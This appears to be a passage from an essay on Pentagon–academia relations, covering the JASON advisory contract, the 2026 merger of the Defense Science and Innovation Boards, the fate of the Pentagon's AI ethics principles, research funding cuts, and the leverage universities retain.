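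That explanation is not very convincing. An official told the secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood that all work under such a contract is ordered separately, so an agency can order a single study. Canceling the contract also stopped other agencies from using it. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) lists the CIA and the Census Bureau among JASON's customers. The official did not know the real reason, and the research office refused to discuss it. Aftergood suspected that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a part. He had no direct evidence, but the Navy had also recently closed its own research advisory committee.

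JASON survived because one of its customers, the National Nuclear Security Administration, offered it a temporary contract in April. The agency, which maintains American nuclear warheads, wanted three studies from the group. In May, members of Congress from both parties wrote that losing JASON's "sober and sound advice" could damage national security, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* reports that the agency then kept the group under contract while the Pentagon worked to restore the old arrangement.

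The Pentagon rehired JASON in 2021 under a contract worth up to $47 million. HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010*, a contract record, lists studies on space systems, cybersecurity and the aging of plutonium. By March 2026 agencies had used almost all the money, and the Pentagon raised the limit, according to GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026). That month it also placed a one-year order for JASON's management, worth up to $7 million, as HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* records. The order came from the research and engineering office, which had needed only one study in 2019.

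The main contract was due to end on August 27, 2026, and in May the Pentagon began looking for an organization to run JASON after that. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* quotes the notice, which limited the competition to university-affiliated defense laboratories and federally funded research centers because of "the need for unbiased research". Mukerji could fairly cite that phrase, but officials may have used it mainly because they must justify limiting a competition.

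JASON survived mostly because several agencies wanted answers to difficult questions, such as how the plutonium in a warhead changes with age. Many of its reports are secret and so do little to reassure the public, but they may still influence decisions inside the government. For example, an agency that wants money to replace old plutonium parts can more easily persuade a congressional committee if independent physicists agree that the parts are wearing out.

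### Two boards become one

In early 2026 the Pentagon merged the Defense Innovation Board with the Defense Science Board, which had produced technical reports for about 70 years. The Department of War said the new Science, Technology and Innovation Board would replace "competing recommendations" with "fast, coherent guidance". When two boards disagree, an official learns that a question is open, and outsiders who can read both reports can more easily challenge the decision, though a busy official may well prefer one set of advice.

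The list of the new board's 33 members gives their names, degrees and military ranks but not their employers. Fifteen have doctorates, and eight are listed with the military rank they held before retiring. At least two, Victoria Coleman of Berkeley and Kelvin Droegemeier of the University of Illinois, are professors. Droegemeier, a meteorologist, ran the White House science office in President Trump's first term. Two more members, Milan Nikolich and James Gosler, work at Johns Hopkins's defense laboratory.

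Those four make up about 12% of the board. At least five of the twelve voting members who considered the AI principles in 2019, or about 42%, worked at universities. Both counts are minimums, since other members may have part-time university posts, but a few uncounted posts could not explain such a large difference.

The new board still has plenty of technical knowledge. Its members include Steven Walker, a former director of DARPA, and Daniel Javorsek, who ran the agency's AI dogfighting program. Others are former senior officials, such as Christopher Miller, who was acting secretary of defense, or investors, such as Shaun Maguire. But the board has lost people with permanent jobs outside the military world, whom outsiders are more likely to believe when they agree with the Pentagon.

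*New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*, in Washington Technology, quotes a former senior official who complained that the board was all white and mostly male, "thereby handicapping its credibility with the American public". The official also wanted the board to study every aspect of AI, including ethics.

Officials gave the board other work first. The initial assignments were tasks that Congress had required, concerning a missile test site on a Pacific atoll, and finding ways to deliver military software faster. Under the Department of War's charter, one permanent subcommittee looks for strategies "to ensure U.S. operational dominance" and another studies innovation, but neither description mentions ethics. The under secretary for research reviews possible members with the secretary's liaison to the White House, so the president's staff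 can have a say in who joins a board meant to give independent advice.

The Pentagon still asks outsiders for help. The Air Force named 14 members to its own advisory board in July 2026, according to *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members* (Smith, 2026). The Pentagon also replaced several top military lawyers and shrank its inspector general's office, according to Washington Technology, so it did not single out academics for cuts. Its leaders seem to have wanted fewer people who could slow a decision.

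A more cautious version of the legitimacy thesis fits some of this evidence. The Pentagon may have needed academic approval only while engineers were protesting, and stopped seeking it once companies were competing for its contracts. It asked for ethics principles the month after Google said it would leave Project Maven, and its January 2026 AI strategy left them out.

The beliefs of the people in charge explain the Pentagon's treatment of the principles better than a need for approval does. By December 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had all won places on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, so the rebellion was over. Yet a month later the Pentagon strengthened the principles by writing them into its directive on autonomous weapons. It set them aside only after a new administration arrived.

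### What academics can still bargain with

Professors have less to withhold from the military than they did when DARPA was building the first AI laboratories, because companies now make the most advanced AI models. Aiken and colleagues noted in 2020 that the Pentagon was no longer the main funder or buyer of militarily useful AI, which weakened its influence over the field as well. Anthropic could not make the Pentagon keep two limits in a contract, even though military users valued its model highly, and a computer science department would have a harder time doing so.

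Universities also need the Pentagon's money more when other money is scarce, but the Pentagon has been a less reliable source since 2025. A version of the 2026 defense bill would have cut the Pentagon's support for basic research at American universities by nearly 5%, according to Washington Technology. In 2025 the Pentagon also tried to cap its payments for university overhead, such as buildings and administration, at 15% of a grant's direct costs, but a federal judge blocked the cap.

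The Pentagon cut social science much more sharply. In March 2025 it canceled 91 studies, including work under Minerva, the program whose grant calls Widder and colleagues had followed over many years. It expected to save $30 million in the first year, a small sum for a department with a budget of more than $800 billion. Continuing to fund the studies would have been a cheap way to keep a reserve of scholars or borrow their authority. Instead, the Pentagon acted like the Navy in Oreskes's history and stopped paying for work that its leaders did not consider useful.

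In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing funding. The government cited security, and it has reason to worry that research it pays for may help a rival army. In September 2025 a House committee reported finding about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese partners. More than half involved institutions connected to China's defense research and industry. A paper with a Chinese co-author need not reveal anything secret, since anyone can read it once it is published, but working together also passes on skills and unpublished results.

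Faculty unions objected to the order. Earlier investigations of foreign ties give professors good reason to be nervous. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics over what they had told funding agencies. Several of those cases failed. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, of hiding his links to China, and dropped the charges a year later. Researchers who remember these cases may avoid legal work with foreign colleagues, and AI research relies heavily on people who trained abroad.

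The order shows how unequal the two sides are. The Pentagon can threaten the grants of 30 universities at once, while a professor can usually refuse only on behalf of one laboratory. Universities have more power when they act together. In October 2025 the White House offered nine of them better access to federal money if they changed policies on subjects such as admissions, and most refused. But they were turning down extra help, and a condition on money that already pays for students and staff is much harder to refuse.

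Academics still have some bargaining power because the Pentagon depends on them for skilled people. Universities train the engineers whom the military and its contractors hire, and DARPA keeps recruiting professors to run its programs. A few researchers also have expertise that companies don't sell, such as how to prove that a particular kind of software can't fail in a certain way. These researchers are in a better position to ask for conditions than professors whose expertise is common.

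The Georgetown survey suggests that the Pentagon could lose some of these people without noticing. Just under half of the respondents saw the chance to influence the Pentagon as a good reason to work with it, and this view was especially common among those who already felt positive about such work. If officials make it clear that they don't want advice, that reason disappears. When respondents imagined their employer bidding on a battlefield project, the most common response was to avoid working on it. Few said they would resign or protest in public.
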